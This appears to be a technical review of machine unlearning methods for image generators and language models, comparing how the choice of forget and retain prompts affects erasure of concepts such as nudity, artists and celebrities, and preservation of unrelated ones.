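With ESD, the related concepts lost 36 points, and the unrelated ones (birds, fruit and furniture) lost 19. UCE destroyed nearly everything in this test. AGE with ImageNet names kept far more, partly because it also left more of the erased concepts in place. A developer who removes a long list of concepts therefore can't rely on the damage being limited to related concepts.

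### Concepts that share a picture with the target

Some of the concepts at risk are linked to the target because they tend to appear in the same pictures, not because they are similar in meaning. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, study harmless concepts of this kind, such as a person for nudity, stars for Van Gogh, and fresh water for the tench, a freshwater fish. They call these concepts CARE, from the paper's title, and their unlearning method ReCARE.

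The method uses pictures of the target concept to choose which words to retain. Stable Diffusion generates 500 pictures, and CLIP picks the 50 vocabulary words that best match each one. The method takes the 100 words picked most often and sorts them into six clusters. It then discards the cluster closest to the target, which contains words like "naked", and the one furthest away, which tends to contain irrelevant names. Finally, it removes individual words that are still too suggestive of the target. This leaves 40 to 70 words, and the whole selection takes under two minutes.

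ReCARE puts these words into generic prompts such as "a photo of a woman" and keeps the model's predictions for those prompts close to the original model's. It also uses the words in the forget term to guide what the model should produce in place of the target.

Kim and colleagues measure this by generating pictures of one such concept and counting how often CLIP ranks it above 80 everyday object names. For "person", the original model scored 0.97. After nudity removal, ReCARE scored 0.94, ESD 0.89 and AGE 0.79. AdvUnlearn and STEREO, which are designed to resist attempts to recover the erased concept, scored only 0.36 and 0.11. FID on everyday captions, where lower is better, did not reflect the decline in AGE, which scored 11.25 against the original model's 14.12.

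This test favours ReCARE, because "person", "stars" and "freshwater" are all on its lists of retained words. The scores show that it keeps what it was told to keep, but they are weaker evidence about harmless concepts missing from the lists. The measure may also depend on the model doing the scoring. When SigLIP, another model that compares pictures with text, replaces CLIP, AdvUnlearn goes from second lowest to highest, with 0.80, ahead of even the unaltered model, although Kim and colleagues say that the ranking of methods holds up. However, the CLIP scores correlated well with people's judgements of the same pictures (0.905).

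Discarding words that were too close to the target or too far from it improved both retention and erasure. Without this filtering, the score for "person" fell from 0.94 to 0.88, and an attack that learns a new word for the erased concept succeeded 27 per cent of the time instead of 11. Retaining concepts too close to the target can therefore undo some of the forgetting, as it did with ChatGPT's list of chapels and shrines.

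In a preliminary experiment, Kim and colleagues kept STEREO as the method and changed only the concepts it used as anchors for preservation. They then counted how often a detector found a person in pictures made from the prompt "a person":

| Anchors for preservation | Share of pictures with a person |
|---|---|
| ImageNet class names | 0.44 |
| Common English words | 0.71 |
| Harmless things that GPT-5 associated with nudity | 0.68 |
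| "person" | 0.64 |
| "figure" | 0.92 |

The ImageNet names, which worked well for AGE on objects, did worst here. GPT-5's list included beaches, yoga and mountains, which have little to do with drawing a body. Oddly, "figure" protected people better than "person" did. There is only one number per list, with no repeated runs, so the gap may be partly chance. Even so, the obvious word may not be the best one to retain.

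*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) presents a different method, also named CARE, that edits the model without training. It uses a small bank of concepts to keep to compute which part of the erased concept is specific to that concept, then removes that part rather than what the concept shares with the others. The method worked best when the specific and shared parts were easy to separate. When they were entangled, erasing the concept more thoroughly still meant preserving the others less well.

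### Protecting neighbours without listing them

A developer who erases Barack Obama from an image model can't list every other public figure the model should retain. In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) ask how well the other figures survive when none of them is available during training. The developer supplies only a generic concept, such as "person" for a celebrity or "robot" for R2D2.

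The method changes the cross-attention weights from $W_0$ to $W$. With $p_e$ as the representation of the erased concept's name and $p_g$ that of the generic one, its two main terms are

$$L_{\text{push}} = \max\big(\text{sim}(Wp_e, W_0p_e) - m_{\text{push}},\, 0\big)$$

$$L_{\text{pull}} = \max\left(m_{\text{pull}} - \frac{\text{sim}(Wp_e, W_0p_g)}{\text{sim}(W_0p_e, W_0p_g)},\, 0\right)$$

where sim is cosine similarity. The push term moves the erased name away from its old representation until the similarity falls to $m_{\text{push}}$. The pull term makes it keep a set share of its original similarity to the generic concept, 40 per cent in the main experiments. Once the weights satisfy both conditions, these terms are zero and stop changing the model. Two more terms hold the generic concept itself fixed and preserve the model's behaviour with an empty prompt.

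Chatthee and colleagues tested the edited models on 50 other celebrities and 50 other artists. They compared each model's pictures with the original's using CMMD, a measure of distance between two sets of pictures (lower is better). Their method gave the best combination of erasure and preservation for celebrities, artists and trademarked characters or products. It preserved neighbouring concepts less well without its two preservation terms, so even a generic retained concept helped protect them.

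They also erased three concepts from FLUX, a newer image generator. A detector found the erased concept in 1 per cent of their method's pictures, which had a CMMD of 240. UCE left the concept in 33 per cent of its pictures, with a CMMD of 268. ESD removed it completely but had a CMMD of 1,512.

For a fair comparison, no method had access to the test concepts, and methods that needed a list of retained concepts received only the generic one. The experiments therefore show what a developer can do without knowing the neighbours, but not whether a good list of neighbours would have done better.

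### Whether to choose near or broad

The results for near and broad selection mostly concern different questions, which is why they can look contradictory. Ko and colleagues asked what happens when only similar classes are retained, while Bui and colleagues asked which concept to protect when the method can protect only one at a time. The CIFAR-10 result doesn't suggest that classes near the target were safe, nor do the NetFive maps suggest that a developer erasing many concepts can ignore more distant ones.

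The forget terms differ too, and this probably matters more than the choice of pictures or words. On CIFAR-10, Ko and colleagues raised the loss on the removed class, which gives the model no particular output to move towards. Bui and colleagues redirected a concept to a specific replacement, and for objects they changed only the cross-attention layers. The first method would plausibly spread damage widely and the second keep it local, but this is a guess, because no experiment here compares the two forget terms with the same retained concepts.

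Ko and colleagues leave open which mixture of near and far examples works best in Stable Diffusion. Until someone tests this, a sensible retain set would cover the model's main uses broadly, with extra examples of the concepts that a trial erasure harms most. The trial should check concepts related to the target, things that usually appear in pictures with it, and some concepts that the original model already generates poorly. The retain set should exclude near-synonyms of the target, even if the trial harms them badly.

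## Writing varied retain prompts for an image model

In a retain set for Stable Diffusion, the prompts matter as well as the concepts, because training ties each picture to the wording of its prompt. SalUn's nudity set had one caption for all 800 pictures. Ko and colleagues used ChatGPT to fill in a template with many different scenes, then generated images of them with Stable Diffusion.

### Matched prompts from a template

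For nudity, the procedure goes like this:

1. Ask a language model how pictures of the target can differ. The answers here were activity, place, time of day and mood.
2. Ask it for several values of each, such as painting or shopping for the activity.
3. Set aside some values of each for testing.
4. Combine the other values into prompts that contain the target.
5. Delete the target from each prompt to get a matching retain prompt.
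6. Generate pictures for both lists with the original model.

One of the published forget prompts is "A melancholic unclad person painting in a bright, airy studio early evening". Its retain prompt is the same sentence without "unclad". The two sets therefore share moods, activities, places and times, and differ mainly in nudity.

If a developer lists six values for each of the four dimensions and keeps two of each for testing, the training values combine into 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 scenes and the test values into 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. The remaining 1,024 of the 1,296 possible scenes mix training and test values, so they belong in neither set. Sixteen prompts make a rather small test, but adding a seventh value to each list and reserving it for testing would raise the number to 81.

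The developer can get more forget prompts by using several words for the target. Ko and colleagues used at least four: "nude", "naked", "unclad" and "undressed". With 256 scenes, four words give 1,024 forget prompts. But deleting the word makes the four prompts for each scene identical, so there are still only 256 different retain prompts.

This may have happened in the original experiment too. The 15 published pairs use four moods, four activities, three places and four times, which combine into 192 scenes, or 768 forget prompts with the four synonyms. If those lists were complete, the 800 retain pictures would have at most 192 different captions. The lists may well have been longer, and Ko and colleagues don't report how many captions were distinct. A developer who copies the method should count the distinct captions after the deletion.

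Deleting a concept's name from a prompt doesn't always keep the concept out of the picture. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that a prompt that never mentions nudity can still produce it. A nude picture in the retain set would train the model to keep what the forget set is meant to remove. Ko and colleagues describe no check for this, but running a nudity detector over the retain pictures would take little compute.

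The retain and forget pictures can match each other, just as their prompts do. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* adds a moderate amount of noise to a nude picture, then has the model remove the noise using the harmless prompt. The new picture keeps the layout but not the nudity. Changing the amount of noise made little difference to the unlearned models.

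The published nudity prompts vary only in what the person is doing, where, when and in what mood, so the set has no direct examples of landscapes, lettering or garbage trucks. A developer who wants to preserve those would need more templates.

### Replacing an artist's name

Deleting the painter's name from "illustrated by Vincent van Gogh" leaves the phrase unfinished, so Ko and colleagues replaced the name with another. They also varied the wording around it, using phrases such as "in his signature style" and "as seen through Edward Hopper's eyes".

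Five of the 15 published retain prompts name well-known painters (Kandinsky, Magritte, Klimt, Hopper and Seurat), and the other ten use made-up names. Some made-up names are plausible, like Maximilian Vermeer, while others are strings of letters, like Fvlgvzswlp Lowlqufgjtl. Prompts with real names protect those painters' styles. Prompts with made-up names presumably produce whatever the model draws for an unfamiliar artist, so they may help preserve its general response to requests for a painting. Ko and colleagues don't compare the two kinds of name, so there is no evidence on the best mixture.

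They say the two sets differ only in the artist's name, but the published pairs don't match that closely. One, for example, puts a whining dog in a cafe by Van Gogh opposite a scared dog over a fence by an invented artist. Every published example in both sets is a picture of a dog. If the rest of the set is similar, it covers many names and phrasings but very few subjects.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

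Ko and colleagues used 800 picture-prompt pairs in each set. The table gives alignment scores on held-out prompts. The full method combines varied data with the restricted gradient.

| Model | Nudity removal | Van Gogh removal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.352 | 0.348 |
| ESD, best variant | 0.329 | 0.330 |
| Gradient difference, varied data | 0.348 | 0.333 |
| Full method | 0.350 | 0.352 |

The full method also removed nudity. On 853 prompts likely to produce it, the detector found 598 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures, 48 in those from ESD-u and none in those from the full method.

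The scores are close together, but small differences can matter. SalUn's repetitive pictures of men in front of walls lowered its score on the nudity task by only 0.04.

For nudity, gradient difference with varied data scored within 0.004 of the original model, so the restricted gradient had little left to improve. For Van Gogh, gradient difference lost 0.015 and did hardly better than ESD-x, which has no retain set, while the full method lost nothing. These varied prompts were evidently not enough on their own for the artist task. The scores also don't reflect some failures. When Ko and colleagues looked at the pictures, they found that ESD-x sometimes ignored the requested style.

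They write that the full method shrinks the gap to the original model 11-fold compared with ESD-u and 20-fold compared with SalUn. These ratios depend on the third decimal place of the full method's nudity score. The ratios follow from a score of 0.350, but another table in the paper gives 0.351, which would raise them to 23 and 40. The difference of about 0.02 between the full method's score and ESD-u's is a better guide.

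### Uniform data against varied data

The most direct evidence for varied prompts comes from the run that combined the restricted gradient with uniform forget and retain sets. Its held-out score was 0.320, compared with 0.351 for varied data and 0.352 for the original model. The gap between uniform and varied data is large on this scale, and varied data avoided nearly all of the loss.

| Update rule | Uniform forget and retain sets | Varied forget and retain sets |
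|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | not reported | 0.348 |
| Restricted gradient | 0.320 | 0.351 |

Ko and colleagues conclude that both the data and the restricted gradient matter. For nudity, the table supports the claim about the data much better than the claim about the gradient. The missing result would show whether the restricted gradient helps more when the data are uniform, which seems plausible but is a guess.

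The bigger problem is that the retain and forget sets changed at once. In the uniform run, the forget term presumably kept raising the loss on a single prompt about a nude person. That could damage the model's general concept of a person or a photograph, whatever was in the retain set. Varied forget prompts might do less of this damage, because nudity is the main thing they have in common. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) treats varied forget prompts as a method in their own right. Some of the 0.031 improvement may therefore come from varying the forget prompts, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

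It is also unclear whether the two runs forgot equally well, because Ko and colleagues report only alignment scores for the uniform run, not a count of exposed body parts. More aggressive forgetting could by itself have lowered that run's score.

The alignment tables also include no measure of spread. A difference of 0.031 is unlikely to be scoring noise alone, but unlearning runs can vary with the random seed, and a single unlucky run would look the same as a real effect. Differences of about 0.002 could easily be due to chance.

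Another limitation is that the held-out prompts use the same template as the training prompts, with new moods and places but the same sentence pattern and subject. With the full method, scores fell by 0.003 on training prompts and 0.002 on held-out ones, so the drop was no larger for new moods and places. These results don't show how well the model would draw other subjects, such as a street scene or a bowl of fruit.

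Rewording the test prompts may matter less than changing their subject. *I-CARE* (2026) measures how unlearning one thing, such as a football field, damages nine others, usually with one test prompt for each. A small experiment with ten prompts instead, including aerial views, heavy rain and crowds, found nearly the same pattern of damage, although the paper presents this only as an illustration. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) uses a stricter split, preserving 40 everyday concepts during unlearning and testing the model on 40 others. The same split would suit Ko and colleagues' method, with whole subjects held out as well as moods and places.

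### An experiment that would isolate the retain prompts

A better experiment would keep the varied forget set, the update rule, the loss weights and the number of training steps fixed. Every retain set would have 800 pictures, drawn from 1, 10, 100 or 800 different captions. If Ko and colleagues are right about overfitting, scores on new prompts should rise with the number of captions. If the scores barely change, most of the original improvement probably came from the forget set.

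Each condition would need several random seeds, and the single-caption condition would need several different captions, because any one caption could be unusually good or bad. Kim and colleagues found that "figure" protected people much better than "person" did. The experimenter should also compare the models at the same level of nudity removal and test them on subjects that appear in none of the retain prompts.

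Repeating the runs with a uniform forget set would show how much each set contributes. Another condition could use 800 varied retain prompts that don't match the forget prompts. The current retain prompts are both varied and matched, so the close contrast between "an unclad person painting" and "a person painting" may be helping the model lose only the nudity.

### Set size and Stable Diffusion 3

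Ko and colleagues also tried different set sizes, always giving the forget and retain sets the same number of pairs:

| Pairs in each set | Training prompts | Held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.336 | 0.339 |
| 800 | 0.354 | 0.350 |
| 1,200 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Original model | 0.357 | 0.352 |

They suggest that the smallest set did worse because the model made more passes over fewer examples. Ordinary overfitting of this kind should have lowered the score most on the held-out prompts, but the score fell by 0.021 on the training prompts and 0.013 on the held-out ones. Too much forgetting, or too little training on the retain set overall, would explain these numbers at least as well.

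The 1,200-pair run isn't a clean comparison either, because it also used a lower weight to balance the two losses (1.15 instead of 1.5). The results give no reason to use more than 800 pairs for this task, but they don't show that 800 is best for other tasks. The 400-pair run still beat the uniform data, by 0.339 to 0.320. If the uniform sets had 800 pictures each, as SalUn's did, then variety made up for having half as many.

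On Stable Diffusion 3, the full method scored 0.370 on held-out prompts, almost the same as the original model's 0.371, and the detector found no exposed body parts in its images. ESD scored 0.332, and the detector found 22. The procedure therefore works on this newer model too. But no run used uniform data, so this test can't show whether the varied prompts were responsible for the result.

### Object names as retain prompts

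Zhang and colleagues' AdvUnlearn method has a much simpler retain set, which consists of 243 prompts of the form "a photo of [object]", with object names taken from ImageNet or COCO. At each step, the training loss compares the model's noise predictions with the original model's on five of these prompts, chosen at random.

The method needs a retain set because its forget term is unusually aggressive. Each step searches for a prefix that would make the current model draw the erased concept, then trains the model to resist it. Without retain prompts, FID was 26.48, compared with 18.18 for ESD, and the images were noticeably worse. With retain prompts, FID was 19.88, but attempts to recover nudity succeeded 65 per cent of the time instead of 43. Zhang and colleagues got a better compromise by changing the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, instead of the image network.

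They used GPT-4 to filter the retain prompts. For nudity, they asked it to find prompts that might lead to sensitive pictures, including ones that emphasise attractive clothing or particular body parts. For objects, it looked for the object's name and synonyms. They then compared the sources of names, with and without the filter, using the same number of prompts each time:

| Source of names | Filter | Successful attacks | FID | CLIP score |
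|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No | 51.4% | 19.09 | 0.301 |
| ImageNet | Yes | 45.1% | 19.10 | 0.299 |
| COCO | No | 38.0% | 18.85 | 0.293 |
| COCO | Yes | 21.1% | 19.34 | 0.290 |

The filter made attacks less successful with both sources and reduced picture quality only slightly. This is good evidence that retain prompts are worth checking, even when they are just a list of objects. COCO's names also allowed better forgetting than the other source's, but the paper doesn't establish why.

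Every change in this table that improved forgetting also worsened text-image alignment, as measured by CLIP score. The original model scored 0.311. COCO names led to lower scores than ImageNet names, even though the test captions also came from COCO. FID hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at picture quality would have missed the loss of alignment.

AdvUnlearn's retain prompts name many objects but don't vary what people are doing or where. That might be why AdvUnlearn did so badly in Kim and colleagues' test of whether a model can still draw a person after nudity removal. The cause might equally be its adversarial training. None of these experiments ran AdvUnlearn with Ko and colleagues' prompts, which would be an easy and useful test.

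### Instructions for the language model

A language model can also write the prompts without a template. *TILDE* (2026) gives it a concept to erase and a related concept to keep, and asks for ten prompts about the related one. Each must describe a simple, plausible scene in five to ten words, with at most one adjective and one comma, and none may mention the erased concept or any obvious synonym or nickname for it. *TILDE* also keeps separate prompt sets for nearby concepts and unrelated content, and uses the same retention prompts for every method it compares.

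These short prompts are probably easier for an image model to follow than Ko and colleagues' long ones, but they cover fewer combinations of detail. There is no direct comparison of the two styles. The words in the GPT-5 list that Kim and colleagues tried don't ensure that any retained picture has a person in it. Asking for scenes with a template that puts "person" in every prompt avoids this weakness.

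Retaining more concepts can weaken removal. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) removes Pikachu while retaining between 0 and 30 other concepts, with six prompts for each. As the retain set grew, Pikachu increasingly reappeared when the method computed its edit from the prompt text. Removal weakened more slowly when the method used the model's internal activations instead. The extra concepts included other cartoon characters, so their similarity to Pikachu may have mattered as well as the number of prompts.

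*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* found that retaining concepts related to the target gave worse results for both erasure and preservation than retaining random or unrelated ones, which suggests that similarity is itself a problem. The method computes its edit directly instead of training the model, so the result may not apply to a retain set of pictures. When unlearning does involve training, it is safer to add related prompts in small batches and check after each batch that the target is still gone.

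## Varying the prompts for the concept being removed

The wording of the forget prompts also affects what an unlearned model can still generate. To remove the actor Henry Cavill from an image generator, a developer would naturally use "a photo of Henry Cavill" as the only forget prompt. Much of the network's response to that prompt, such as a face, a body and the layout of a portrait, isn't specific to him, so training that suppresses the whole response can also damage pictures of other people. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham and colleagues argue that, for this reason, erasing "man" makes a model worse at generating women.

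*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* blames the same overlap for much of the harm done by methods that edit cross-attention values directly.

Erasing a concept by its name alone can also leave too much of it in the model. According to *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), methods such as ESD depend on the particular prompts used during erasure, so a differently worded prompt can bring the concept back. Adding reference pictures covers more of the concept but may suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose.

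### Putting the name in context

Pham and colleagues' remedy, Diversified Unlearning, describes the target with a set of prompts instead of a bare name. For methods that train on the network's noise predictions, they use diversified prompting, which changes the forget term to

$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(k + c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta}(k + c_n)\rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ is the original model, $\theta'$ the one in training, $c_e$ the name to erase, $c_n$ its replacement and $k$ a context drawn from a list. If the context is "waving", the model learns to treat "Henry Cavill waving" as the original model treated "a man waving". Another step might add "in a red suit" to both prompts. Because both sides share the context, the loss is lowest when the model replaces the person but keeps the wave or the suit. A forget term with only the bare name has no such check on the rest of the prompt.

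GPT-5 wrote the contexts from a template and an example. Pham and colleagues then generated several pictures from each prompt and kept the prompt only if a recognition model consistently found the target in those pictures. They used 20 prompts per concept.

### Mixing context into the name

Varying the prompts works badly for methods like UCE, which edit the cross-attention weights using only the text representation. The text encoder blends the words of a prompt, so suppressing its output for "Henry Cavill waving" also suppresses "waving". Pham and colleagues report that this often led to severe over-forgetting.

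For these methods they use embedding mixup, which blends a little context into the vectors for the name's own tokens. At each position $i$ occupied by the name, the new vector is

$$f(c_e)_i = \alpha\,\tau(c_e)_i + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\tau(c)_i$$

Here $\tau$ is the text encoder's output and $C$ is a small set of related phrases, such as "a man" and "a human". The other tokens, such as those for "a photo of", keep their original vectors. Pham and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.999, so only a thousandth of the mixture comes from the context. They also add the context phrases to the concepts that the edit must preserve.

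### Ten celebrities at once

In the main experiment, Pham and colleagues erased ten celebrities together, including Cavill, Margot Robbie and Elon Musk. They tested ESD, UCE, adversarial preservation, AGE and a newer method called ACE, each with bare names and in its diversified version. They then generated pictures of the erased celebrities and of 15 others. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that takes both pictures and text, rated each picture's resemblance to a reference picture of the celebrity from 0 to 4. The table gives these ratings as percentages.

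| Method | Erased celebrities, bare name | Erased celebrities, diversified | Other celebrities, bare name | Other celebrities, diversified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.78 | 5.50 | 31.68 | 46.15 |
| Adversarial preservation | 13.55 | 6.10 | 14.97 | 51.15 |
| UCE | 4.48 | 2.83 | 31.42 | 24.40 |
| AGE | 18.84 | 12.59 | 6.98 | 12.59 |
| ACE | 29.45 | 13.53 | 76.72 | 75.05 |

ESD and adversarial preservation both erased their targets more thoroughly and preserved the other celebrities better, so weaker erasure can't explain the better preservation. ACE also erased its targets more thoroughly, and it preserved the others about as well as before. The diversified AGE has the same score in both columns, which may be a copying error.

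UCE preserved the other celebrities less well, but its pictures of them became more similar to the original model's according to CLIP. It may have kept the composition and clothing while losing the faces. When Cavill was the only target, the diversified UCE preserved others slightly better than the ordinary one (90.95 against 88.97).

Pham and colleagues don't report repeated runs, but they give two scores, 80.03 and 82.37, for what appears to be the same test of ESD on Cavill. This suggests that differences of about two points mean little. The changes for ESD, adversarial preservation and UCE in the ten-celebrity test are much larger.

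### Why the mixture contains so little context

More context in the mixture made UCE worse at preserving other celebrities and hardly affected erasure:

| $\alpha$ | Erased celebrities | Other celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Bare name | 4.48 | 31.42 |
| 0.999 | 2.83 | 24.40 |
| 0.99 | 2.79 | 23.00 |
| 0.95 | 3.05 | 15.37 |
| 0.9 | 2.53 | 13.10 |

This is a good practical reason to keep $\alpha$ at 0.999. Pham and colleagues also offer a theoretical one. If $x$ is the name's vector, with $d$ dimensions, and the added vector behaves like random noise, the ratio of signal to noise is proportional to

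$$\frac{\alpha^2\lVert x\rVert^2}{(1-\alpha)^2 d}$$

The expression falls quickly as $\alpha$ moves away from 1. With 768 dimensions and a name vector of length 1, it is about 1,300 at $\alpha = 0.999$, 13 at 0.99 and 0.1 at 0.9, where the noise outweighs the name. They conclude that a smaller $\alpha$ would weaken erasure because the method would lack an accurate description of its target.

But this depends heavily on the length of the name's vector, which the paper doesn't give. If it were as long as the noise, the expression would still be 81 at $\alpha = 0.9$. The name and the context phrases go through the same encoder, so similar lengths seem more likely. The table doesn't support the argument well either, because at 0.9 erasure stayed strong and only preservation suffered.

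The context phrases may be part of the problem. When Pham and colleagues mixed in random noise at the same weight instead, the score for other celebrities rose to 36.95, better than with the bare name, and erasure was almost unchanged at 2.85. They suggest that phrases like "a man" have their own links to other concepts, while noise has none. So for UCE, the benefit doesn't seem to come from describing the target in realistic situations.

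### Objects and nudity

The results for objects were also mixed. Pham and colleagues erased five Imagenette classes together and used the same top-five measure as Bui and colleagues. Diversified prompts raised the score for the other five classes from 63.4 to 91.2 per cent for ESD and from 60.4 to 91.6 per cent for AdvUnlearn, the adversarial training method, but lowered it from 93.5 to 76.1 per cent for AGE and from 75.3 to 56.8 per cent for ACE. With bare names, AGE removed its targets from only 64.5 per cent of pictures, compared with 95.4 per cent with diversified prompts, so some of its lower score on the other classes may be due to more thorough erasure.

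Training on diversified prompts sometimes removed the object less reliably when the test prompt simply named it. For simple prompts such as "Image of Cassette Player", ESD removed the object 93.4 per cent of the time after training on bare names but 69.2 per cent after training on diversified prompts. Adversarial preservation showed a similar drop. Including the bare name among the varied forget prompts seems a sensible precaution, although Pham and colleagues didn't test it.

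For nudity, the forget prompts included "nudity man" and "nudity portrait". Pham and colleagues counted exposed body parts in images generated from the 4,703 prompts used in the ESD paper, and measured FID and CLIP score on 30,000 COCO captions. Each cell below gives the result with the bare word, then with diversified prompts.

| Method | Exposed body parts | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
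| Original model | 743 | 14.04 | 31.34 |
| ESD | 377, 212 | 14.71, 14.05 | 30.82, 31.06 |
| Adversarial preservation | 355, 172 | 14.71, 14.21 | 30.98, 31.01 |
| AGE | 300, 244 | 14.41, 13.82 | 30.99, 31.00 |
| UCE | 253, 196 | 14.85, 14.87 | 31.27, 29.30 |
| ACE | 39, 49 | 14.63, 16.02 | 30.85, 30.84 |

ESD, adversarial preservation and AGE produced less nudity with no loss on the COCO captions. UCE also removed more nudity, but its CLIP score fell by almost two points. That is a large drop, since every other score is within half a point of the original model's. FID did not reflect this loss of text-image alignment. ACE got slightly worse at removing nudity, and its FID rose.

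Pham and colleagues trained the cross-attention layers for the diversified versions, while earlier work on nudity usually trained the other layers. The improvements for ESD and similar methods may therefore come partly from the choice of layers. The celebrity experiment doesn't seem to have this confound.

Pham and colleagues also tried to recover erased concepts with adversarial prompts, descriptions that avoided the concept's name, and noise added during generation. The diversified versions were usually harder to attack, but not for every method or attack.

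### How detailed the contexts should be

To find out how much context helps, Pham and colleagues erased Cavill using ESD and prompts at four levels of detail. The simplest prompts had him perform one action, such as gesturing. The next level added another person, and the third also added an object, as in Cavill listening to a man beside a bookshelf. The most detailed prompts described scenes such as Cavill jogging across a bridge at dawn beside a man in a campaign T-shirt.

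Even the simplest contexts worked better than the bare name. The third level gave the best balance of erasure and preservation, and erasure got worse at the fourth. Pham and colleagues think that less of the training signal concerns Cavill when the network must also process the bridge, the light and the other man. This is plausible, but they tested only one person with one method. Ko and colleagues removed nudity using forget prompts about as detailed as the fourth level, with a mood, an activity, a place and a time, so the limit on useful detail may vary with the target and the method.

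Contexts can also fail because they don't suit the target. To erase the style of the artist Kelly McKernan, Pham and colleagues used prompts such as one for a fox with a bushy tail, a subject they say McKernan never painted. They suspect these prompts evoked the style too weakly, which might explain why varied prompts did little to improve the erasure.

The number of prompts mattered much less. With 5, 10, 20 or 50 simple prompts, ESD scored between 86.9 and 90.1 on other celebrities, compared with 82.4 with the bare name. Resemblance to Cavill fell from 8.20 to 0.35 or less in every case. A developer could therefore start with five or ten prompts and spend the remaining effort checking that each one produces the target.

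### Better preservation with the same retain term

Diversified prompting uses a retain term only if the original method had one. ESD has none, yet its score for other celebrities rose by 14 points with diversified prompts. Adversarial preservation has one, and its score rose by 36 points even though the rule for choosing what to preserve stayed the same. But that rule searches for a new concept at each step, so different forget prompts may have led it to different concepts. UCE is a poor test of the prompts' effect because its diversified version also preserved more concepts.

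The ESD result shows that a model can keep more without any change to its retain set. It also gives more reason to suspect that part of the improvement Ko and colleagues found when they compared uniform and varied data came from the forget prompts, which they changed along with the retain prompts.

Although the objective has separate terms for forgetting and retaining, the forget term can also train the model to retain concepts. A forget term that turns "Henry Cavill waving" into "a man waving" trains the model to keep drawing people who wave. Varying the contexts in the forget prompts may therefore help preserve other concepts, as the retain set does.

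### Paraphrased questions for language models

For a language model, the closest equivalent is to ask for the same fact in different ways. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) give an example of how narrow forgetting can be. They had a model unlearn an invented author's genre using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. The probability of the right answer to such a question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001, but for the same question in Hindi's usual script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

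Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, tested whether paraphrasing the forget questions improves unlearning. Their method, JensUn, trains a language model to answer "No idea" to forget questions and to match the original model's predictions on retain questions. The forget set had 100 questions about five historical events, including the Salem witch trials and the 1986 Challenger disaster. They compared training for 60 epochs on the original questions with training for 10 epochs on the originals plus five paraphrases of each, which is about the same amount of training.

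A fact counted as forgotten only if the model failed on every test paraphrase, both with and without other questions in the prompt. The retain test used 100 questions about related events that were absent from training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Forget questions, no paraphrases | Forget questions, five paraphrases | Retain questions, no paraphrases | Retain questions, five paraphrases |
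|---|---|---|---|---|
| JensUn | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.4 | 56.0 |
| NPO | 3.0 | 6.0 | 14.1 | 44.8 |
| SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO | 29.0 | 32.0 | 45.4 | 50.4 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 2.0 | 48.8 | 46.8 |

The original model scored 76.0 on the forget questions and 60.1 on the retain questions. Paraphrases made little difference to forgetting, but they helped three of the four methods keep other knowledge, and NPO gained over 30 points. The RMU runs also appear to differ in learning rate, so they provide little evidence about the effect of paraphrases.

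Singh and colleagues also paraphrased the retain questions, so this experiment has the same weakness as the one on uniform and varied image data. The only number of paraphrases they tried was five, so there is no evidence that five is better than two or ten. Data augmentation also helped more than extra training steps alone in *iShumei-Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), an entry in an unlearning competition.

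Forget questions can vary in direction as well as wording. The training data in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* include reversed questions, which state a fact about the Challenger disaster and ask which event it belongs to. After NPO training on direct questions only, the model could still answer reversed questions for 92 per cent of the facts. After training on the fuller data, it could answer none. Retain accuracy barely changed under NPO, from 40.8 to 39.8 per cent, but rose from 23.8 to 45.2 per cent under gradient difference. The fuller data also contained new kinds of retain questions, which may well explain that gain.

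How a model first learned a fact also affects how well the fact can be unlearned. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports that unlearning was consistently more effective in models that had learned each fact from several paraphrases than in models that had learned it from a single description. This is of little use to someone removing facts from a finished model, but a developer who expects removal requests could add paraphrases during fine-tuning.

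Using more varied forget examples can also do harm. When Skow and colleagues used forget examples in every language, the model lost more of the facts it was meant to keep and became worse at generating text in several languages. They therefore choose only a few languages for the forget set, favouring those in which the model's representations of translated questions are most similar to its representations in the other languages. Compared with choosing languages uniformly, this reduced the amount of targeted knowledge still accessible through the remaining languages by 7.8 to 27.3 per cent.

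## Choosing retain text for a language model

Suppose a developer wants a language model to forget Benedetto Varchi, an Italian historian born in Florence. The forget set will contain questions about him. The retain set could contain questions about Florence, other historians, other people's birthplaces, or unrelated topics.

### Kinds of neighbour

The example comes from Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta's *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2026), which distinguishes three kinds of neighbour from general knowledge. If a forget question asks where Varchi was born, the retain set might include questions like these:

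| Kind | Relation to Varchi | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct neighbour | Appears in a fact about him | Which river runs through Florence? |
| Indirect neighbour | Shares his profession, period or field | In which language did Petrarch write his sonnets? |
| Syntactic neighbour | The question has the same form | Where was Nelson Mandela born? |
| General knowledge | None in particular | What is the chemical symbol for gold? |

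These kinds of neighbour overlap. "Where was Petrarch born?" is both an indirect and a syntactic neighbour, so a model that gets it wrong after unlearning may have lost some knowledge of Italian writers or some ability to answer questions about birthplaces.

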